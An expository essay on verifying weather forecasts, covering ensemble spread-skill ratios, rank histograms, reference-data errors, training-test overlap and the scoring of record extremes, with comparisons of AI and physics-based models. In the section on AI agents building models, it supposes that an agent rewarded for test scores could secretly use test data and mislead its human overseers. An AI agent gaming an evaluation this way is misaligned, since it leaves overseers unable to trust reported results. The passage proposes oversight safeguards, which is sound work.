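Hurricane forecasting gives an overseer nearly ideal conditions. In 2025 the agency issued 240 forecasts in the Atlantic and 298 in the eastern Pacific, each for several lead times, and all were on record before the outcomes occurred. A rough answer arrives within five days and the final one within months, and the errors in the best track are small compared with most forecast errors.

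Evacuating a coast also doesn't change the hurricane, so people can act on a forecast and forecasters can still find out whether it was right. A court that jails a suspect can't find out what he would have done if released. A hurricane agency that forecast deaths would have the same problem, because a good warning would save lives and make the forecast wrong.

Even in hurricane forecasting, the agency's grades always apply to a slightly older version of the model. DeepMind changed the software that locates storms in the model's output in September 2025, during the season that the agency was grading. It put a newer version into operation that October, and in 2026 it raised the number of forecasts in each ensemble from 50 to as many as 1,000. By the time the agency published its 2025 grades in March 2026, the model that had produced most of the graded forecasts was no longer the latest. Rerunning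 a new version on old storms helps, but the developer already knows how those storms turned out. In August 2026 the company released the 2025 models for anyone to run, so the agency can also keep a frozen version running beside each new one and grade both on new storms.

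## Ensemble weather forecasts: testing whether the stated uncertainty is right

The hurricane agency grades a track forecast by how far it misses. A forecaster can also state in advance how large the miss is likely to be, and an overseer can grade that statement separately. A power company that knows tomorrow's temperature forecast could be off by 5 degrees can keep a spare generator ready, but it will have no reserve if the forecaster wrongly promises accuracy to within 1 degree.

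Weather centres estimate this uncertainty by running a model many times with slightly different starting conditions or random changes inside the model. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. The scatter of the members is not guaranteed to match the forecast error, so the centres have to check whether it does.

AI ensembles now run routinely alongside physics-based ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its first, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025) and replaced it with a second version on 12 May 2026. The second version produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each reaching 15 days ahead (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS v2*). ECMWF also has experimental AI forecasts that reach up to six weeks ahead (Snell, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026) and a system, now moving into real time, that forecasts directly from observations (ECMWF, *From observations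 to forecasts*, 2026).

### The outcome as one more member

If an ensemble represents its uncertainty perfectly, the weather that occurs is statistically like one more member. Someone given the $M$ forecasts and the outcome, shuffled and unlabelled, would have no way to tell which was the outcome. Statisticians call this property exchangeability, and it determines how large the forecast error should be.

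Let $X_1,\dots,X_M$ be the members, $\bar X$ their mean and $Y$ the outcome. Under exchangeability they all have the same average and the same variance $v$ over many forecasts, and any two of them have the same covariance $c$. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is then

$$E(\bar X-Y)^2=\underbrace{\frac{v}{M}+\frac{M-1}{M}c}_{\text{variance of }\bar X}+\underbrace{v}_{\text{variance of }Y}-\underbrace{2c}_{\text{shared part}}=\Bigl(1+\frac1M\Bigr)(v-c).$$

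The ensemble variance, $s^2=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_i(X_i-\bar X)^2$, has an expected value of $v-c$, so the expected squared error is $(1+1/M)$ times the expected ensemble variance. The 1 comes from the outcome's scatter around the centre of the distribution, and the $1/M$ comes from estimating that centre from only $M$ members. The $1/M$ term adds 2% with 50 members and 50% with two.

The spread-skill ratio compares the two sides of this equation. *GenCast*, which introduced an earlier AI ensemble from Google DeepMind, defines it in this form (*GenCast* (2023) calls it the spread/skill ratio):

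$$\text{SSR}=\sqrt{\frac{(1+1/M)\times\text{average }s^2}{\text{average }(\bar X-Y)^2}}.$$

A value of 1 is ideal. A value below 1 means the ensemble is too narrow for its errors, or overconfident, and a value above 1 means it is too wide.

At a ratio of 0.65, the stated standard deviation is 65% of the real one. If errors follow a normal distribution, a stated 90% interval extends 1.645 stated standard deviations on either side of the forecast, which is 1.645 × 0.65 = 1.07 real ones. That interval covers about 71% of outcomes, so the outcome falls outside it on nearly three days in ten instead of the one in ten a user would expect.

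A low ratio can also come from bias. Suppose an ensemble's spread and its random error are both 2 degrees, but its forecasts are also 1.5 degrees too warm on average. The total error is $\sqrt{2^2+1.5^2}=2.5$ degrees and the ratio is 0.8. An overseer who reads this as overconfidence might ask the developer to widen the ensemble. Widening the spread to 2.5 degrees would raise the ratio to 1 but would not correct the bias.

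### Two tests that look behind the average

A rank histogram would reveal the bias. It shows how often the outcome falls in each possible place among the members when they are sorted from lowest to highest. With $M$ members there are $M+1$ places, and in a reliable ensemble the outcome lands in each equally often. With 49 members, each of the 50 places should hold 2% of outcomes, so 4% should fall outside the ensemble's range. A U-shaped histogram indicates an ensemble that is too narrow, because the outcome lands beyond the members too often. A dome indicates one that is too wide, and a slope indicates bias. In the warm-biased example, outcomes would fall too often at the cold end.

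The histogram is less good at showing whether the ensemble widens on the right days. Suppose that half of all days are calm, with a forecast error of 1 degree, and half are unsettled, with an error of 3. An ensemble that gives a spread of 2.24 degrees every day has an overall ratio of spread to error of 1, yet its 90% interval covers nearly every outcome on calm days and only 78% on unsettled ones. The histogram would show about 6% of outcomes falling outside a 49-member ensemble, instead of the 4% expected from a reliable one. But an ensemble that is slightly too narrow every day could produce the same figure.

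To separate these cases, evaluators group forecasts by spread and compare spread with actual error in each group. If spread tracks error, the groups lie along a diagonal line. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) points out that the line is flat if the spread is right on average but contains no information about individual cases. *Xaurora* (2026) notes that multiplying every spread by the same number moves the line without changing its slope, so the ensemble's spread has to respond to the weather of the day.

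Small ensembles complicate this test because their spread is sometimes large or small by chance, which flattens the line even for a perfect ensemble. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) shows how to measure this effect by treating each member in turn as the outcome and comparing it with the rest. These stand-in outcomes are drawn from the ensemble itself, so any flattening must come from its size. In ECMWF's forecasts several weeks ahead, the effect was large enough that an evaluator could have mistaken it for a fault in the model.

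### An AI ensemble that starts from raw observations

Most AI weather models depend on a physics-based system for their starting conditions, but Aardvark Weather forecasts directly from satellite, ship, balloon and ground station measurements. It produces a single forecast with no estimate of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) turned it into an ensemble by adding randomness at two stages. They added random noise to the stage that processes the observations, which gave seven versions of the starting state. They then ran the model forward seven times from each version while randomly switching off 5% of its internal units (a technique called dropout), which produced 49 ensemble members.

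They tested it on 337 forecasts from 2018, a year kept out of training, using the ERA5 reconstruction of past weather as the truth. The table gives the spread-skill ratio averaged over six variables. The last column gives the share of outcomes that a stated 90% interval would cover if errors were normally distributed and the ratio were the same everywhere.

| Lead time | Spread-skill ratio | Implied coverage of a 90% interval |
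|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.60 | 68% |
| 1 day | 1.03 | 91% |
| 5 days | 0.95 | 88% |
| 10 days | 0.93 | 87% |

These results are good from day 1 onward, and Almeida and colleagues did not adjust the spread afterwards. They are averages, though, and the ratio varied somewhat between variables. At day 1 it ranged from 0.91 for temperature near the ground to 1.10 for sea-level pressure. In the starting state it ranged from 0.68 for north-south wind down to 0.43 for a measure of pressure about 5 km above the surface. At a ratio of 0.43, a stated 90% interval would cover only about half of outcomes.

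The ensemble was far too confident about the current state, yet its stated uncertainty was nearly right a day ahead because dropout supplied 87% of its variance at day 1 and 96% at day 10. In physics-based ensembles, uncertainty about the starting state dominates at day 1. Almeida and colleagues also trained a version whose forward-running stage was trained only on starting states without noise. Observation noise supplied 25% of that version's variance at day 1, compared with 14% in the matching version trained on noisy starting states. Dropout was therefore partly making up for missing uncertainty about the starting state. The total was nearly right because two errors offset each other, which may not happen in other conditions.

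In one experiment, withholding data from the most influential satellite instrument raised the part of the variance attributed to observations by 66 to 84% in forecasts one to four days ahead. But that part was so small that the total variance changed by at most 4%. If losing the instrument made the forecasts much worse, the ensemble would become overconfident at a time when its users needed a warning.

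The rank histograms were close to flat on the model's global grid. At day 1, between 3.1 and 5.5% of outcomes fell outside the ensemble's range, depending on the variable, compared with 4% for a perfect ensemble. The histograms also showed a fault that the ratio did not. For pressure about 5 km up, 3.6% of outcomes were above every forecast in the ensemble and 1.7% were below every one, so the forecasts were slightly too low.

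At weather stations the ensemble was mildly overconfident. The ratios were 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature and 0.80 to 0.97 for wind speed. Between 6 and 8% of temperature readings fell outside the ensemble. If the errors were normally distributed, ratios that low would put roughly 5 to 8% of readings outside it, so the two tests agree. In 6.6% of cases at day 1, the wind was calmer than every member had predicted, over three times the expected 2%. Almeida and colleagues point to the last stage of the model, which converts the gridded forecast into station values without adding any uncertainty.

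The ensemble's uncertainty estimates were useful even though they were imperfect. Almeida and colleagues calculated how much a user would save by protecting against unusually high or low values whenever the forecast probability justified the cost. On a scale where the historical average scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1, the best score at ten days ahead was 0.07 for the original single forecast and 0.32 for the ensemble.

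The study covers a single year, so it provides little evidence about rare weather patterns. The developers had also used the ratio to help choose the dropout rate, so it was not a fully independent test.

### Errors in the record count against the forecast

The derivation compares an ensemble with the true outcome, but evaluators have only a record of that outcome. Independent errors in the record add their variance to the measured squared error. The usual correction, given in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025), is to subtract that variance before comparing the squared error with the spread.

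If a large, perfect ensemble has a spread and a true error of 1 degree, and the record it is checked against has an error of 0.75 degrees, the measured error is $\sqrt{1+0.75^2}=1.25$ degrees and the ratio of spread to measured error drops to 0.8. Ten days ahead, when the spread and the true error might both be 3 degrees, the same record lowers the ratio only to 0.97. Errors in the record therefore matter most at short range. They could also explain Almeida and colleagues' station results. A perfect ensemble would get their temperature ratios of 0.84 to 0.93 if the errors in the readings were 37 to 54% as large as the measured forecast error.

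When a forecast and the record used to check it share errors, the forecast looks more accurate than it is. A weather centre's analysis, its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, blends observations with a short forecast from its physics-based model, so it can share that model's errors where observations are few. Scoring against that analysis would then penalize an AI model that doesn't have those errors.

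Something like this may have happened to ECMWF's AI ensemble. Lang and Magnusson (2025) report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that, at short lead times, it could appear less skilful than the physics-based ensemble when they scored both against the centre's own analysis, but not when they used observations from weather stations and balloons. Almeida and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble's ratios also depended on the reference, most of all at short lead times. With ERA5 as the reference, its day-1 ratio for near-surface temperature was 1.97, so its stated uncertainty was nearly twice what its measured errors justified.

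Sometimes a forecast disagrees with the record because the record is wrong. In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) set out to study the mistakes of GraphCast, a single-forecast AI model from Google DeepMind. On about 7% of mornings, its six-hour forecasts over the Ethiopian Highlands were up to 5 degrees colder than the ERA5 record. ERA5's temperatures jumped from day to day, while GraphCast's forecasts and ECMWF's physics-based short forecasts did not. Nothing unusual in the clouds, rain or humidity could explain a sudden warming.

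Christensen and colleagues traced the jumps to temperature reports from the wrong time of day. Quality control usually rejects these reports, but those that get through can warm the map over an area about 1,000 km across because there are so few other stations nearby. If a record were wrong by 3 degrees on 7% of mornings, the ratio of spread to error for a perfect ensemble with a 1-degree error would fall from 1 to 0.78. The spread of ERA5's own uncertainty ensemble was only slightly wider when errors were large. On the tenth of days with the largest errors at Addis Ababa, the error was 3.0 degrees and the spread was 0.51, compared with about 0.45 on other days.

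When a predictor that is better than its evaluators disagrees with the record, the error may be in the record. Christensen and colleagues could determine which was wrong because they had a second forecasting system and the original station reports. An overseer with only the predictor and the record would probably have blamed the predictor.

When no single record is good enough, evaluators can use several. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable measures for the potential operational utility of AI NWP rainfall forecasts*, scored rainfall forecasts for Africa separately against three datasets that combine satellite estimates with rain gauges. After recalibrating every model in the same way, they found that the AI models had a median advantage of about 5% over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but the ensemble did better in dry highlands. Agreement across the three datasets makes these findings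 more credible, but the datasets are not fully independent because they all use infrared satellite images and rain gauges, and a fault in either could affect all three.

### What an AI model should have to show before use

In October 2025, more than 200 experts met to discuss how to evaluate AI weather models before operational use. The World Meteorological Organization's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports a concern that many AI developers now train their models to optimize the scores that forecasters used to calculate after making a forecast. Optimizing some scores leads to forecasts that are too smooth, and optimizing others leads to forecasts with too much rain. The participants planned a joint comparison of AI and physics-based models on a shared dataset, with attention to neglected regions and to any overlap between training and test data.

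*Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) asks whether it is circular to train and judge a model with the same score. This is not cheating, because on new data a model can get a good average proper score only by forecasting well. But the score does not measure some properties, such as physical realism. The designers of a physics-based model build in laws such as the conservation of mass, while in an AI model physical realism is at best an "acquired trait". If an AI model behaves realistically in ten test cases, there is therefore less reason than with a physics-based model to expect the same in the eleventh. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports, for example, that the new single-forecast version of ECMWF's AI model represents rising and sinking air more realistically, but that this did not translate directly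 into better scores.

Bröcker and colleagues also warn that anyone supplying forecasts has an incentive to overrate them, and can do this even with objective scores, by choosing the variables and periods that make the forecasts look good. They want tests on which AI models do badly, but see no systematic way to find such tests. At present, experienced people find faults by looking at maps and noticing, for instance, rain over a desert. The first version of AIFS ENS produced false traces of rain in arid regions.

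#### Fewer years left for testing

A fair test needs weather data that the developers did not use in training, and they keep training on more recent data. Lang and Magnusson compared the first AIFS ENS, trained on data up to 2023, with the physics-based ensemble over the year from March 2024. According to ECMWF, the developers trained the second version on data up to the end of 2024, which includes ten months of that test year. They had good reason to use the extra data, since Clare and colleagues found that recent data improves the forecasts, but those months cannot also provide a clean test of the second version. The published scorecards for that version cover January to March 2026, so they include no northern summer.

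Nath and colleagues knowingly accepted some overlap to test over more years. This is defensible if everyone knows about it, but it probably favours the AI models. Bröcker and colleagues urge caution even with the usual test periods of one or a few years.

*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for people who supply forecasts to farmers. It treats only real-time forecasts and years after the training period as fully independent tests. Rain gauges and ERA5 describe the same storms, so a model trained on ERA5 has in effect already been trained on what the gauges recorded. Testing in a different region has the same problem, because a model trained on global data has been trained on every country. Developers can also contaminate a test year without training on it, by choosing the model's features according to how well they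 work in that year.

A year yields only about nine six-week forecasts that don't overlap in time. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) notes that comparatively few studies have examined spread and error in forecasts weeks to months ahead.

#### When the live system differs from the tested one

Aitken and colleagues would also require suppliers to disclose every difference between the system they tested on past weather and the one they run live. Such a difference mattered in 2026, when ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system that provides the starting conditions (the analysis) for AIFS. ECMWF (2026) says the new analysis was more accurate, but the AI forecasts became worse. Clare and colleagues report that the first version of AIFS had errors up to 20% larger in temperature near the ground. The model had learned to work with the old analysis,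 including its quirks. Retraining on data from the new analysis removed the problem, apart from a small loss of accuracy in Arctic temperatures.

The AI model had not changed, so an overseer who monitored only its version number would have missed the problem. ECMWF caught it before the upgrade by testing the two systems together. A company that downloads the model and supplies its own starting conditions needs to do the same.

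Uncertainty estimates can go out of date in a similar way. Lang and Magnusson found that the first AIFS ENS had too wide a spread for a range of variables above the ground. They think this was probably because it used the same variations in starting conditions as the physics-based ensemble. Those variations were too large for the AI model, which made smaller errors.

#### When AI agents build the model

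Weather researchers have largely relied on trust and reputation to ensure that developers keep their test data separate. Aitken and colleagues point out that this fails if AI agents design the model and the people responsible don't know what the agents did. An agent rewarded for a high test score may find a way to use the test data, and an honest researcher could then vouch for a contaminated result. Aitken and colleagues propose requiring that humans be able to certify that the developers followed the rules, but they do not settle how. People might give agents only narrow, well-specified tasks, or future AI systems might let others verify which information went into each decision.

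A prospective test avoids most of this problem, because no agent can train on weather that has not happened. Aitken and colleagues recommend registering each forecast publicly as it is made. A company that wants to keep its forecasts secret could leave them with a trusted third party, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint that anyone can later check against the original. Prospective tests take time, however, and as with DeepMind's hurricane model, the results may describe a version that the developers have already replaced.

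### What a perfect ratio can hide

An ensemble can pass the spread tests and still be as uninformative as the rain forecaster who says 30% every day. For example, the temperatures on 8 June in each of the past 50 years can be used as an ensemble for the next 8 June. If the climate is stable, its ratio is 1 and its rank histogram is flat, but the ensemble is the same whether a heatwave or a cold front is on its way.

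In Almeida and colleagues' comparison, an overseer who chose between the two ensembles on the ratio alone would have picked the poorer forecast. At day 1 their ensemble had a ratio of 1.03 and the physics-based ensemble had 1.24, so theirs looked better calibrated. But its CRPS, which measures accuracy and calibration together, was 71% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, and by day 10 it was still 9 to 17% worse.

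An ensemble that does contain information can still pass while being consistently wrong. Dirkson and Buehner prove that spread can equal error even when the ensemble's swings are too large or too small, and show that the rank histogram can miss this too. Suppose each day's temperature departs from the seasonal average by a predictable part and an unpredictable part, both normal with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. A large ensemble exaggerates the predictable part by 50% and has a constant spread of 3.35 degrees, just enough to cover the extra error. Its ratio of spread to error is exactly 1 and its rank histogram is flat. But when the predictable part is 6 degrees above average, the ensemble centres on 9, and the outcome falls below that centre 84% of the time. On cold days the outcome tends to fall above the centre, so the two errors cancel in the histogram. Sorting the forecasts by spread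 doesn't reveal the problem, because the spread never changes.

Dirkson and Buehner propose comparing the members with the outcomes directly, to check whether they have the same average, the same variability over the test period and the same correlations. The exaggerating ensemble would fail this check because its members have a standard deviation of 5.6 degrees, compared with 4.2 for the real temperatures. They show that this kind of fault is plausible in an operational ensemble, and warn that a centre can make such forecasts worse by adjusting the spread to improve the ratio.

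Global averages can also hide local failures. On average, Almeida and colleagues' ensemble predicted temperature at weather stations at least as accurately as the original Aardvark at every lead time. But at about 30 Pacific stations, its errors two to four days ahead were up to 13% larger than Aardvark's. An overseer on a Pacific island should ask for those results separately, and one worried about heatwaves should ask how the ensemble did on the days when it forecast unusual heat. A single test year may contain only a few independent hot spells in any one place, too few to show whether the stated uncertainty was right.

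## Record-breaking weather: scoring forecasts of rare extremes

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts would favour tornadoes. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into one table.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
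| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Some districts scored 100% for all three months, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre. A district gets that score automatically if it has no tornadoes and nobody forecasts one.

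The forecasts were still informative. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's warnings and fewer than 1% of his all-clears. Gilbert proposed the measure now called the critical success index, which the US hurricane agency uses for rapid intensification. It divides the number of correct warnings by the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast or occurred, so Finley scored 28/123, or 0.23. Gilbert also suggested removing the hits expected from luck. A hundred warnings issued at random would have been right about 1.8 times, and subtracting 1.8 from both 28 and 123 lowers the score to 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he gave a false alarm, which gives 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores 0 on all three measures.

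Peirce also worked out the average profit from a forecast, quite possibly the first analysis of this kind. Finley's warnings were worth having if each correct one saved more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times the cost of a false alarm. But the table has errors. Finley admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some warnings counted as false alarms may have been followed by tornadoes that nobody reported.

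### Grading only the disasters

Finley's 2,680 easy successes hid his performance on the occasions that mattered. The obvious remedy is to grade forecasters only on extreme events, and people often do. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which everyone asks whether the forecasters saw it coming. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the aftermath of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

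Scoring forecasts only when extreme weather occurs rewards forecasters who always predict it. Suppose extreme heat has a 20% chance of occurring on 100 of 1,000 summer days and can't occur on the other 900. An honest forecaster says 20% on the risky days and 0% on the rest, while an alarmist says 90% every day. On the 20 days when the heat arrives, the honest forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.64 and the alarmist's is 0.01. Over all 1,000 days, the honest forecaster scores 0.016 and the alarmist 0.794.

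Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They demonstrated it by simulating outcomes with a predictable part (variance 1/3) and an unpredictable part (variance 2/3). The first forecaster knew the predictable part and stated the remaining uncertainty correctly. The second always gave the long-run distribution. The third, an "extremist", knew as much as the first but added 2.5 to every forecast.

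| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has by far the worst CRPS over all cases but the best over the highest 5% of outcomes. Very high outcomes are usually due in large part to luck. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, so even a perfect forecast looks much too low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the same point about calibrated forecasts in general.

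The problem isn't specific to the CRPS. Suppose an evaluator multiplies any proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome $y$. A forecaster who believes in the distribution $g$ then does best by reporting

$$f(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}.$$

If the weight is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, a forecaster scores best by reporting that the outcome will certainly exceed the threshold. The distortion matters most when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulations, the honest forecaster still scored best on extreme cases when the predictable part of the outcome was large enough. Selecting cases by the forecast is also safe. For example, an evaluator can take all the days on which a forecaster gave extreme heat at least a 50% chance and check how often it occurred.

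### Scores that keep the false alarms

The last column of the table gives a score that concentrates on extremes and still ranks the three forecasters correctly. The ordinary CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible value, while the threshold-weighted CRPS adds them up only above a threshold $t$ that the evaluator has fixed in advance:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,x)=\int_t^\infty\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge x\}\bigr)^2dz.$$

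The threshold-weighted CRPS gives the same result as raising every forecast value and outcome below $t$ to $t$ and then calculating the ordinary CRPS, where lower scores are better. Suppose the threshold is 40 degrees and the day is equally likely to reach 38 or 42. An honest forecaster who reports those odds scores 0.5 whichever happens. An alarmist who is certain of 42 scores 0 on the hot days and 2 on the others, an average of 1. The alarmist would do better if only the hot days were scored, but does worse when every day is scored.

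The weighted score can't distinguish forecasts that differ only below the threshold, so an overseer needs the ordinary score as well. It can also make a good forecaster harder to identify. Lerch and colleagues simulated comparisons in which about five outcomes were expected to fall in the tail. For very extreme thresholds, tests using weighted scores picked out the correct forecast less often than a test using the ordinary logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecast for giving low probability to what happened. A forecaster who is wrong about the extremes is often wrong elsewhere too, and the weighted score discards that evidence.

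Sometimes, though, forecasters do differ in how well they predict extremes. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of meteorologists' temperature forecasts with automated ones. Ordinary squared error showed no significant difference, but a threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists were better at extremes. That difference is relevant to an overseer deciding where to keep human forecasters.

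Scoring forecasts of heavy rain needs a further adjustment. If a detailed model predicts a storm of the right size 10 km from where it occurs, a point-by-point score penalizes the model twice, once for the false alarm and once for the miss. The same score penalizes a blurry model that predicts no storm only once. Loveday and Hertneky therefore treated all the forecast values in a neighbourhood around each weather station as an ensemble, and scored it with a threshold-weighted CRPS. They compared Google DeepMind's GraphCast with a physics-based model that has a 3 km grid, using 32 months of forecasts for the United States. With neighbourhoods of similar size, the physics-based model predicted extreme rain better than GraphCast only at short lead times.

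Extreme Weather Bench, a collection of case studies from 2020 to 2024, uses a simpler safeguard. McGovern and colleagues added "marginal" days to its heatwaves, freezes and severe storms, so a model that always predicts disaster does badly on some cases. This reduces but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, because people still chose the cases knowing what had happened. For the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, only one of three AI models predicted the peak temperature better at every lead time than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. None beat HRES on the overnight lows. All three beat it on the marginal temperature days, but the AI models generally predicted too much risk on marginal storm days.

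### The case against AI on records

AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so they may fail when the weather goes beyond anything in those decades. In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported this failure in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind speed on a patch of land, about 28 km across at the equator, went beyond its most extreme ERA5 value for that calendar month in 1979–2017. In 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared HRES with three AI models that issue a single forecast, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Over all cases, the AI models were more accurate than HRES at most lead times, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. On the records, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead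 time. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models forecast too few record-breaking events and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if each model's forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme weather in its training data. HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to HRES's use of physical equations, which still hold when the weather breaks a record. They recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel and not relying on AI alone for warnings.

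They knew about the forecaster's dilemma and checked for it in several ways. HRES's errors over all cases were similar in size to those of the AI models, so it wasn't routinely over-predicting extremes. They also calculated precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that a model had forecast. HRES did better on the two measures combined. Finally, they selected cases by forecast, taking those in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate, though on far fewer cases. That version of GraphCast had been tuned on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year, so if anything the comparison favored GraphCast.

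### A mean forecast and a single run

These checks make it unlikely that HRES won by exaggerating. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues raised a different objection, which is that the two kinds of forecast are not meant to be the same thing.

Developers trained these AI models to minimize squared error, and the forecast that does this is the mean of the possible outcomes. If a day is equally likely to reach 38 or 42 degrees, the best forecast by this measure is 40. HRES is a single physical simulation, which would show either 38 or 42. If the old record is 41, the AI model never predicts a new record, though one occurs half the time. HRES predicts about the right number of records. Wessel and colleagues conclude that comparing the two confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

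This explains the missing records better than it explains the larger errors. On days that reach 42 degrees, the mean forecast is always off by 2 degrees, while the single run is exact half the time and off by 4 degrees the other half, giving it a root mean square error of 2.8 degrees. A simulation that was only a random draw from the right distribution would therefore do worse than the mean, even on record days. The mean and a single run also differ least at short lead times, which is when Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap.

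So HRES had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time. A random ensemble member would do so about half the time. HRES may have had better information about those days, or its forecasts may have suited the data that evaluators used as the truth.

### Ensembles tested on record heat

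Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast), with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. They tested the ECMWF ensemble both as issued and after a standard statistical correction of its bias and spread, since weather services seldom use the raw output. They scored forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead, mainly against the HRES analysis, from which each HRES run starts.

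| | Physics-based, raw | Physics-based, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CRPS over raw, all temperatures, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in Brier score over raw, records, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Observed records per forecast record, 3 days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records above every member, all lead times | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

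The AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS for records was also 20–24% lower (better) than the raw ensemble's. They had better Brier scores for records than the raw ensemble in every region, though WeatherGen's lead was only 1–2% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes.

The third row of the table is one half of a test called tail calibration. An evaluator adds up the stated probabilities of exceeding a threshold and compares the total with the number of times it happened. The raw ensemble's probabilities implied 100 records for every 148 that occurred. The corrected ensemble had the opposite fault, and the AI ensembles were nearly right. The other half of the test concerns how far the outcome went past the threshold $t$. For each outcome $y$ above $t$, the evaluator calculates

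$$F_t(y)=\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)},$$

which is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $y$, given that the threshold falls. If the forecasts are right, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For both AI ensembles, the largest departure from an even spread was less than 0.02.

The corrected ensemble had a better spread-skill ratio than the AI ensembles but still predicted too many records, so good calibration in general doesn't guarantee good calibration for records. The raw ensemble was overconfident throughout, with a spread-skill ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times and about 0.88 at five days. Outcomes fell above all its members much more often than below them. The AI ensembles' stated uncertainty was about right whether they forecast a narrow range or a wide one, except that WeatherGen was slightly overconfident when its spread was large.

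The share of records above every member is easy to understand, and it matters to a forecaster who reads the top of the ensemble as the worst case. In London, during the heatwave of July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 and 36 hours earlier. But this share is not a proper score, because it counts only the days when a record fell. Even a perfect ensemble misses some. If it has $M$ members and gives a record the correct probability $p$, the expected share of records above every member is

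$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{M+1}}{(M+1)\,p}.$$

With 50 members, that share is 20% when the chance of a record is 10%, and 79% when the chance is 1%. An ensemble can also lower its share by predicting too much heat, which is probably how the corrected ensemble matched WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 also had more members, but having 64 instead of 50 would only cut the 20% to 15%. None of this comes close to explaining the gap between 9–17% and 39–45%, and the proper scores support the same conclusion.

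### Further past the record

Zhang and colleagues had predicted that probabilistic AI models would struggle too, because they learn from the same history. Two of them repeated this suspicion to Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, and said they were testing it. Another group, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), published a test first. *Beyond the record* compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble on forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2022, made two to ten days ahead.

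Van Velthoven and colleagues defined a record more strictly than Wessel and colleagues did. Both studies used a version of WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021. Wessel and colleagues counted records from 2017, so some of their "records" may have been lower than temperatures already in the model's training data for the same place. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted from 2021. They also raised the threshold step by step beyond the old record, in units of the standard deviation of that month's yearly extreme.

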